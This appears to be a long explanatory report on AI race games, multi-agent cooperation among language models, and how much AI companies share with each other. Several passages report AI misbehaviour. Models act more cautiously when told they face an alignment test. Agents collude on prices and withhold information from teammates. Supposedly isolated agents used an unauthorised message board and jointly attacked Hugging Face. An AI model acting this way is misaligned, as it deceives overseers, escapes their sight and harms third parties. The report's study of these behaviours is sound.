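| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice against either opponent. At 60 and 90 percent, these payoffs form a stag hunt, so each player does best to match the other. (Between about 13 and 51 percent they would form a prisoner's dilemma, but the experiment did not include a risk in that range.)

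Players who can change their choice also have an incentive to play Unsafe just once, which is enough to finish half a step ahead of a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that one move carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback. The player who makes it can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying level.

### What people did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to be related to how often that person played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they played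 Unsafe.

The researchers added the 10 percent condition after seeing these results. Participants in that condition played Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than in the other two. But the three conditions ran in different months and used different groups of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants at 10 percent risk and 23 percent at 60 percent risk. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant.

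Fernández Domingos and Han then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people for patterns they had not predicted. In the clearest pattern, the odds of playing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had played Unsafe on the last move. People may have been responding to their opponent's choice with the same choice, but some pairs may also have been more aggressive than others from the start. The link was much weaker in a separate analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

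The paper is named after the other pattern. People who were behind seemed more likely to play Unsafe, but this depended on what had happened in the previous round. The figures below come from the paper's most detailed analysis.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| Only the opponent played Unsafe | −8% |
| Only the player played Unsafe | +19% |
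| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

Players who were ahead were significantly more cautious only when both players had played Safe in the previous round. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each person's first-round choice (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate suggests that being ahead went with less caution. In the simpler analysis, which ignores the previous round's combination of moves, people who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often, if there was any difference.

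Cause and effect are also hard to separate because people get ahead by playing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these links as causal, and all their predictors together explain only a small part of the variation in people's choices. Fear of falling behind is a plausible reason for some of the Unsafe play, but the experiment does not show that it caused any.

### Which strategies would spread

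Fernández Domingos and Han explored where such responses might lead by modelling a population whose members tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try a random strategy. Each member follows one of four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change their move. The other two copy the opponent's previous move after the first round, but Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe.

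Always Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy is to open with Unsafe and then copy the other player. This adds little safety, because two players who use that strategy keep copying each other's Unsafe choices.

Conditionally Safe does best at the 90 percent level, partly because it earns points even when it loses. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, it falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, but it never risks a setback and earns 16.6 points in an average race. Two players who always play Unsafe can expect only 6.8 points each. Two Conditionally Safe players play Safe throughout and can expect 59 points each. Always Safe does not do best at any of the three levels, because an opponent can beat it with a single Unsafe move.

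Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues rebuilt this model in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). When its members reliably copy whoever earns more, they play Unsafe 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. The model therefore predicts that Unsafe play collapses as the risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, but the experiment found no change over that range.

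Fernández Domingos and Han get a better match by assuming that people barely respond to payoffs. In the best-fitting version, someone who compares their strategy with one that earns 10 points more switches to it 52 percent of the time, barely above chance. But a population that picked among the four strategies at random would also play Unsafe about half the time, so the match is weak evidence that people were using these strategies. The model is more useful for showing why unconditional caution fails in this game and why a cautious player needs some way to respond.

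### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the game, each in 30 races against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano played Unsafe 54 percent of the time, close to the human figure of 56 percent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

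The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for the five models with published rates at each risk level. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
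| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe on almost every move when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. This policy also earns the most for two copies that always make the same choice. At the lowest risk, they earn 61.2 if both play Unsafe and 59 if both play Safe. At the highest risk, they earn 6.8 if both play Unsafe and 59 if both play Safe. The choices alone don't show whether the model calculated this.

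Groups with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues compared the first five rounds of every race with 11 common patterns, and people produced all 11. All of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two of these patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4 nano had nearly the same average as people, but more than half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, with 48 percent of the total weight in a statistical model of their choices. The weight was similar for Claude Sonnet 5 (51 percent) and Claude Opus 5 (43 percent), but only 4 percent for GPT-5 nano. Pham and colleagues point out that the Opus 5 figure is not evidence of reciprocity. Two copies that see the same risk level will make the same choice, so each one's moves predict the other's even if neither is responding to the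 other. The same problem could affect the Sonnet 5 figure. Races between different models would be a better test of whether a model rewards a rival's restraint.

For some models, instructions in the prompt had a larger effect than the level of risk. In some races, the prompt described the company's executive as having one of six levels of willingness to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 51 percentage points for GPT-5 nano, 61 for Claude Sonnet 5, 82 for Claude Opus 5 and 98 for GPT-5.4 nano. People's measured willingness to take risks made no such difference, although a disposition is not really comparable to an instruction. If a company uses an AI agent to make such decisions, the agent's caution may depend heavily on how the company describes itself.

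### Races with three to five companies

Only the two OpenAI models played in larger groups. GPT-5 nano played Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither model showed the steady rise in unsafe play that most theories of restraint predict as competitors are added.

These races are a poor test of that prediction, though, because adding players also changed the payoffs. Pham and colleagues used a formula from *To regulate or not* that divides the same 4 points per round among all the companies. If everyone plays Safe, each company gains 1 point per round in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five. The prompts also grew longer with more players, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

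In the larger races, when the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5 nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described an executive who was very willing to take risks, it played Unsafe more often in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because companies that had already played Unsafe more often were more likely to be in front. The people who played Unsafe while ahead could also have been ahead because they had played Unsafe more often earlier.

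### Whether the players understood the game

People had to pass a test on the rules before they could play, and 27 of the 471 recruits failed it. Pham and colleagues ran a much longer test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba that was not one of the seven models.

The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always read single-round payoffs correctly. But it correctly worked out the current state of a race from the race's history only 37 percent of the time, updated the state after a new move 22 percent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy was 52 percent without help and 76 percent when the prompt included the result of the calculation.

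Rewording the game also changed how this model played. Pham and colleagues set the same rules in different stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. First-round choices stayed the same, but choices over the whole race differed by up to 34 percentage points from those in a plain version. Six comparisons between a story and the plain version showed a difference when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe. The model never played Unsafe in the technology story, whatever the risk level, but did so up to a third of the time in other stories.

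The researchers did not fully separate the effect of the letters from other differences between the races, and the model failed a test of whether it understood these versions. Its changing choices are therefore weak evidence about its attitude to risk. Larger models would probably do far better at the arithmetic, but nobody checked whether the seven could follow the race or would play a reworded version in the same way. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which had to correct its first results against the raw records, concludes that ensuring that such games measure what they should is harder than ranking the models.

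### From the game to developers and deployed agents

A language model may act more cautiously in a test than in actual use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the models were first told that this was a test of their alignment with human values. All 20 models became less willing, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Labeling the two options in a game Safe and Unsafe may similarly suggest to a model that it is being tested.

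*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were being tested. Noticing a test may affect a model's behavior less than being told what the test is for. Even so, a model's choice of the word "Safe" is weak evidence that an agent would delay a product to finish a real safety check.

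Language models are also doubtful substitutes for the people who run AI companies. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared models before and after the training that makes them helpful and acceptable to users. In games of many rounds, the models without this training predicted human choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In single-round games, the trained models usually did better. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the training leads models to predict behaviour people approve of, and so to miss much of the retaliation and reciprocity that builds up over repeated play. The study tested how well models predict people's choices, which may differ from the choices models make themselves, but an AI race has many rounds, and trained models are least reliable as substitutes for people in games of that kind.

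Language models do not always err on the side of caution. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models that played developers, regulators and users trusted less and defected more than standard game-theoretic agents. Dave, Truong and colleagues built a more detailed simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), in which language models act as the strategy teams of AI companies and divide their budgets among research, safety and products. They present it as a source of hypotheses to test on real companies, which is also a sensible way to treat the simulated races.

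The human experiment has different limits. Its players were individuals competing for a few pounds, and they could not talk, make agreements or hide their moves. Most importantly, a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to a reckless rival, but not whether fear of a shared disaster would make them hold back together.

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, and can negotiate with and deceive one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions held between 2020 and 2024. The companies usually ended up racing, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Teams sometimes agreed to slow down,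 but they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. Cooperation usually came about only when a government imposed it, for example by nationalising the companies.

This game is closer to the situation of real developers, but the evidence from it is less rigorous. The evidence consists of what three facilitators remembered and concluded, with no comparison group, and the game's designers wanted to raise awareness of the dangers of advanced AI. The designers also built the game around a race, as Fernández Domingos and Han did, so neither can show how likely real developers are to start one.

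## Whether AI agents come to cooperate for ends of their own

When two AI agents cooperate, there are three likely reasons. The task may reward cooperation, so that each agent gets more of what it is pursuing. The agents may have a habit of cooperating, learned from human writing or from training to be helpful. Or they may be copies of one model and so tend to make the same choice. Only cooperation that depends on the rewards comes from an agent's own goals in the strict sense. An agent may cooperate out of habit even when doing so leaves it worse off, and two copies may make the same choice without either considering what it would gain.

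As in the simulated AI races, researchers can rarely tell from an agent's choices alone why it made them. They can learn more by changing one condition at a time. An agent that cooperates to gain rewards should stop when cooperation no longer increases them, for example in a round that it knows to be the last. An agent that cooperates out of habit should continue in that round, but it may stop if the same game is presented with a different story. Agents that cooperate because they are copies of each other should cooperate less with a model from another developer.

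### Learning to cooperate from rewards

Agents that have never seen human text cannot have absorbed habits from it. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, trained such agents at DeepMind by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring rewards. In a game called Gathering, two agents earned rewards by collecting apples. Each could also fire a beam that removed the other from the game for a while, but firing earned no reward in itself. When apples were plentiful, the agents learned to leave each other alone. As apples became scarcer, they learned to fire at each other to have the apples to themselves. Their restraint when apples were plentiful was hardly cooperation, since neither agent had much to gain by attacking.

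Agents with larger neural networks, which can carry out more complex strategies, were more aggressive, firing more often at every level of scarcity. But in the other game, Wolfpack, which calls for close coordination, agents with larger networks cooperated more.

Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is harder for such agents, even when the same two meet repeatedly. Each learns only from its own results, and defecting gets it a better result whatever its partner is currently doing, so both often end up defecting.

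### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found a way for self-interested learners to escape this trap. They used a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both agents earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and its partner loses 1. Cooperating therefore always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

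Each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs. Each program cooperated with randomly set probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The learning agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. Cooperation then developed in three steps, which the researchers also reproduced separately.

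First, the learning agents became able to work out from the early rounds what kind of opponent they had and adapt their play to it, because no single strategy does well against so many different programs. They did this within a single game, without any change to their neural networks, an ability called in-context learning.

Second, the adaptable agents were open to extortion. An extorter rewards cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile and keeps most of the gain. Suppose an extorter always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates 75 percent of the time after its partner cooperates. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 now and raises its expected income in the next round by 0.75 × 2, or 1.5. An adaptable partner will therefore learn to cooperate. If it always cooperates, it earns 0.5 per round, while the extorter earns 1.25.

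Weis and colleagues froze an adaptable agent, so that it could still respond within a game but no longer changed between games, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 1.25 per round with one training method and about 0.9 with another. Each agent would have earned 1 under full cooperation.

Third, two extorters trained together got each other to cooperate. Each still adapted during a game and still tried to steer its opponent towards cooperating, so both cooperated more as the game went on. Training then reinforced those choices, and cooperation also grew from one game to the next.

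Both training methods led to cooperation when agents trained in a mixed population and weren't told whom they were facing. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only against other learning agents, because they had never needed to become adaptable, or if they knew from the start whom they were facing, because they had no need to work it out during the game.

This is strong evidence that cooperation can come from an agent's own goals, because each agent learned only from its own reward and had no human text to imitate. But the evidence comes from small neural networks playing one game. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, so agents able to reason back from the last round would have had reason to defect throughout. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but this may not be true of stronger agents. The third step was also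 unreliable with one of the two training methods, as some pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation and then fell back into mutual defection. Rivals of unequal ability might never get past the second step, because if only one agent can steer the other, it has no reason to give up extortion.

### When an agent's choice is evidence about its partner

Two agents might cooperate even in a single encounter if each thinks that the other reasons as it does. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop this idea mathematically. They study agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are trying to predict, and so predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. In one example, two identical copies of an AI agent play a prisoner's dilemma. The argument for cooperating has four premises:

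1. Agents that are alike tend to make the same choice in the same situation. They may be alike because they come from the same base model, or because they have separately learned the same solution.
2. An agent is uncertain about its own choice until it makes it. Its choice is then evidence about what a similar partner will choose.
3. A rational agent should take the action that it would be the best news to learn it had taken.
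4. The agent earns more if both cooperate than if both defect.

An agent that accepts all four should cooperate if it is confident enough that its partner is like it.

The third premise is the principle of evidential decision theory, and many philosophers reject it. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice will cause. Its choice cannot change what a separate partner does, so defecting earns more whether the partner cooperates or defects. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the dispute to 1969, and philosophers have not settled it.

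An embedded equilibrium is a stable result among agents that accept the evidential argument. No agent can expect to gain by changing its choice, given what the change would indicate about similar agents. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each agent assumes that the others will keep their choices. Mutual cooperation between exact copies is an embedded equilibrium because a copy that considers defecting has to expect its twin to defect too. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their idealised agents come close to a subjective version of this equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best given its own beliefs about how alike the agents are. The proof assumes that a true description of the world is among the possibilities the agents consider at the start.

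If partners are similar but not identical, how alike they must be depends on the payoffs. Suppose that a partner makes the same choice with probability m and the opposite choice otherwise. An agent that reasons evidentially does better by cooperating if

m > (T − S) / (T − S + R − P)

If the two laboratories from the single race left the decision to AI agents, each agent would cooperate only if it expected the other to match its choice more than 84 percent of the time. With a prize of 120 instead of 12, the threshold would be 98 percent. A large prize therefore undermines cooperation based on the agents' similarity, much as it undermines cooperation based on future exchange.

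Agents from rival developers may be much less similar. Each developer trains its models differently and can give its agents different goals and instructions. Two agents that agree on thousands of test questions could still differ on whether to cooperate. A developer could even profit by building an agent that resembles its rival's in every test and then defects. However, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models from different companies made similar errors and similar strategic choices. One possible reason is that the companies train their models on overlapping data.

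An agent that could read its partner's code would not have to guess whether the partner will cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. When both sides use it, neither gains by switching to another program, but cooperation fails if their code differs at all. A less fragile program cooperates unconditionally 1 percent of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent would do. Two of these programs always cooperate with each other, and against a program that always defects, this program defects 99 percent of the time. Both approaches require each side to show the other its code, which competing AI companies have strong reasons not to do.

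### How language models judge likeness

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason from similarity. They told each of nine models how similar its partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, before it played a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player got a payoff of 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and its partner got 0.

Six of the models always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. With these payoffs, the formula above gives a threshold of 75 percent. The threshold drops to 50 percent if a partner that doesn't match defects, as the models usually assumed.

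Of the other three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, even when its partner was supposedly identical. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a similarity of 80 percent, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher levels. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level. An agent that cooperated because its partner was similar would therefore have lost to GPT-5.4 mini.

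The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and seldom about the joint result. This suggests that much of the cooperation was self-interested, though a model's explanation may not show what produced its choice.

However, the models were poor judges of similarity. When Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of five models recognised it as meaningless, and even those two sometimes cooperated at a score of 100 percent. Another test used very hard exam questions. When the score measured how closely two models' answers agreed, the models almost always defected and earned 1.02 on average. When each model instead read the other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, the average rose to 1.62, because the models cooperated based on a similarity that their answers did not show.

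### Language models in other social dilemmas

In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 agents would cooperate without being asked to. They put the agents in competitive situations, with prompts that avoided any hint that cooperating might help.

In one experiment, two firms selling the same product set their prices over up to 1,200 rounds. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of 6, while a perfect cartel would have charged 8. In the reported run, firms that could not communicate settled at about 7 by round 400. Firms that could talk began agreeing on prices within the first 30 rounds and ended near 8.

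In another experiment, 100 agents had to leave a room through three exits. After 30 rounds, an average of 92 had escaped when they could talk to those nearby, compared with 88 when they could not. By round 50 nearly everyone had escaped in both cases, so talking made little difference.

The University at Buffalo's *Robot teamups* (2025), which announced the study, credits the models with an "innate ability" to discover the advantages of cooperation. Wu and colleagues argue that the slow rise in prices is evidence against a ready-made habit of cooperating. Higher prices also brought higher profits, so rewards probably played a part. But both firms ran on the same model, which was presumably trained on many texts about price wars and cartels. The price game, which is also an example of collusion, therefore cannot distinguish between the three reasons for cooperating.

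Newer models show little general tendency to cooperate when researchers tell them to maximise their own score. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with that instruction in four social dilemmas. Without any added arrangement to encourage cooperation, the newer models defected nearly every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games.

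The researchers then tried several arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. In the table, 0 is the score if everyone defects and 1 is the score if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average score after a simulated population of users repeatedly switched to whichever models earned more.

| Arrangement | Average score | After users switched models |
|---|---|---|
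| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with a short record of each one's past | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Changing partners, with a longer chain of records | 0.23 | Not measured |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on each move | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. Mediators and contracts did best at first, but both need somebody to carry out the terms. Repeated games need no enforcer, so they more closely resemble the situation of rival companies or states. Cooperation in those games was far from complete until selection had removed the models that played them badly. Selection that rewards selfish success can therefore increase cooperation where the rules make cooperating benefit the agent, and reduce it where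 they don't.

The models mostly gave self-interested reasons for their choices, but only some of their responses to changing incentives fit self-interest. In some of the prisoner's dilemmas, varying the chance of another round between 70 and 90 percent hardly affected cooperation between fixed partners. This is consistent with self-interest, since a 50 percent chance is enough for repeated exchange to sustain cooperation with these payoffs, but it does not show that the models would stop cooperating below that level. When partners changed every round, the models cooperated more if further rounds were less likely, which is the opposite of what self-interested players would be expected to do. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

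The last round of a game is a better test of whether an agent cooperates for what it can gain. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, including in games the models knew would last ten rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. An agent that cooperates only to keep its partner cooperating would behave this way.

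Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time at first and 57 percent of the time in the last round, when its partner could no longer respond. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in that round. Habit is the more natural explanation, although Affonso notes that the model may not have reasoned back from the end of the game. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round, so it missed the gains from cooperating with a willing partner.

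The company that developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size or reasoning ability. Over several generations, cooperation fell from 50 to 1.5 percent among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8 to 57 percent among Google's. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. Developers can evidently change how readily their models cooperate within a few years, whether or not they mean to, so a result for one model is a poor guide to its successor.

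Earlier tests also found effects that payoffs alone can't explain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Lorè and Heydari, who found that GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on the story around a game, such as whether its partner was a casual friend or a diplomatic contact. The same survey reports that after its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for good, even if the partner later cooperated, as in the grim trigger strategy.

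### Agents that exchange findings

Agents can also cooperate by passing on information, which the sender keeps. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with groups of ten agents that all ran on the same model. The agents earned revenue by completing tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held at first. Sending a piece cost nothing and earned nothing. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

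If every agent had asked for what it needed and sent what others asked for, a group would have completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents completed 79 percent of that. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 percent, while groups of the less capable o3-mini completed 50 percent.

To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all completed more than 90 percent of the possible tasks. When the system made the requests and left the answers to the models, all three completed less than 20 percent. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information. That is less certain for o3-mini, which had answered 95 percent of requests in the ordinary version of the game and may instead have handled the automatic requests badly.

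Copies of one model therefore don't always help each other, even when people tell them to and they lose nothing by helping. Purely self-interested agents would have had no reason to send or withhold information, because their own revenue was the same either way. A small bonus for sending correct information made the withholding models share more, which suggests that their own payoffs did affect their behavior.

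Agents that build on each other's findings can make faster progress. Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, set up automated laboratories, each a team of language-model agents that reads earlier papers, runs experiments and writes up the results. The laboratories uploaded their papers to a shared archive, where the others could find them. Each laboratory looked for prompting methods that would help a small model, GPT-4o mini, answer 500 mathematics problems.

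The small model initially got 70.2 percent of its answers correct. One laboratory that could consult its own earlier papers raised this to 78.2 percent over 40 papers. Three laboratories that worked at the same time and read each other's papers reached about 79.8 percent. They got there sooner than laboratories working in isolation, but used more computing power.

Schmidgall and Moor built sharing into the system, so the agents did not choose it. They also gave all the laboratories the same goal and offered no prize for finishing first. The result is an example of the speed effect without the rivalry effect. To learn whether such laboratories would share for their own ends, researchers would have to give them competing rewards and let them withhold their findings.

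### From simple games to rival agents

Simple games may not predict how advanced agents will behave. The prisoner's dilemma appears many times in language models' training data, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this is why the models they tested did best in that game. A weak agent may also cooperate only because it can't work out how to profit by defecting, and it could stop cooperating as it improves. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. More realistic simulations avoid some of these problems, but they make it harder to tell whether an agent that doesn't cooperate is unwilling or unable to.

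Simple games are more useful for testing explanations than for making forecasts. The experiments at Google identified varied opponents in training as a condition that developers could look for in larger systems. The similarity tests showed that models accept meaningless evidence of likeness, a weakness that could matter wherever agents meet strangers. Researchers can also study separate traits, such as how well an agent judges whom to trust or whether it keeps a promise that is against its interest, and check in fuller simulations whether those traits predict cooperation.

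Agents have also cooperated outside such games. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Together they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for several days.

These agents' behavior is weak evidence of how rival companies' agents would act. They all belonged to one company and may have run on the same model, so they could have acted alike without bargaining. Agents working for competing companies would have different training and instructions, and one agent's owner might lose when the other's gained. The incident shows that agents can find ways to communicate that their developer did not intend, but it gives no reason to expect that one company's agent would pass a valuable finding to a competitor's.

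## What AI companies share and where they stop

The companies that build these agents share some of what they know with their rivals. They publish safety research, test one another's models and pass on warnings about attackers. Some also let anyone download a trained model. But they now keep secret many training methods that they would once have published.

### Capability research

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's size and training data, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, along with the training method and the amount of computing power, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One DeepMind researcher said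 they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer today.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score AI developers on how much they disclose, gave 13 companies an average of about 40 out of 100. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the researchers changed the questions between the two editions, which may explain part of the fall.

The omission of training methods from the GPT-4 report and DeepMind's six-month publication delay both fit the idea that firms share less once a finding can earn money. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, a better training method could win paying customers within months. Companies also had safety reasons to withhold such methods, so it is unclear from the GPT-4 report which reason mattered more. DeepMind's delay more clearly suggests a commercial motive, because six months of secrecy would do little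 to contain a dangerous method but would preserve a head start.

Companies still gain something by publishing, since researchers want credit for their work and may prefer an employer that lets them publish. Secrets are also hard to keep, because staff take what they know to their next job. California, where several of the companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor.

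A model that can do AI research may soon be the most valuable thing for an AI company to withhold. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research skills to themselves. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help competitors. Ten interviewees said companies could use scarce computing power more profitably on their own research. But ten thought the need for revenue and investment would push companies to release their models. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, so those who agreed may not be typical.

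### Why some companies give away weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A company that releases them lets anyone, including rivals, run and modify the model. But the weights don't reveal the training data or the full method, so the company keeps much of the knowledge that went into the model.

Some companies can afford to share models because they make their money elsewhere. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not the company's business, so releasing its Llama models did not undercut its revenue. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains when more people can run them. Toyota similarly opened its fuel-cell patents so that other carmakers would help create demand for filling stations. Anthropic had a similar reason to publish its Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to other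 software, in 2024. The standard is more useful to Anthropic when rivals use it too, and OpenAI adopted it the following year.

A company that sells access to its models can still release the weights of models that are no longer its best. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, the larger of which roughly matched its existing o4-mini on reasoning tests. Two days later it launched GPT-5 and kept the weights private. The open release could help OpenAI attract developers and weaken rivals' cheaper products while giving up little of its lead.

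Meta changed its policy on releasing weights in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark without releasing them, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Releasing weights is therefore a business decision that a company can reverse when its plans change, and rivals cannot count on it as they could on cooperation from a partner in a repeated exchange.

In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and the software developer Simon Willison reports that the company published its own position three days later. It denied ever having advocated a ban on open weights but warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks. It also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of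 a stronger one. Both positions suit the companies that hold them. Anthropic sells access to its models and would lose customers to good free ones, while Nvidia would sell more chips if such models spread. Self-interest doesn't make either argument wrong, but neither argument is evidence that the company making it is concerned for its rivals.

### Safety research and tests of rival models

Companies publish safety research more freely, and sometimes collaborate on it. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a joint paper on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. They urged developers to consider how their training choices might make that reasoning less revealing. A company that shares such work loses little advantage over its rivals, and it benefits if one of them avoids an accident that would hurt the whole industry.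 It may also gain favour with regulators and recruits.

However, safety research can overlap with capability research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a way to train AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour, partly as a contribution to safety. OpenAI later used the approach to turn its language models into ChatGPT. A company may therefore hesitate to publish a safety method that could also improve a competitor's product.

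In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each gave the other access to models it had already released and switched off some safeguards outside the models, such as filters that would have interfered with the tests. They published the results in August.

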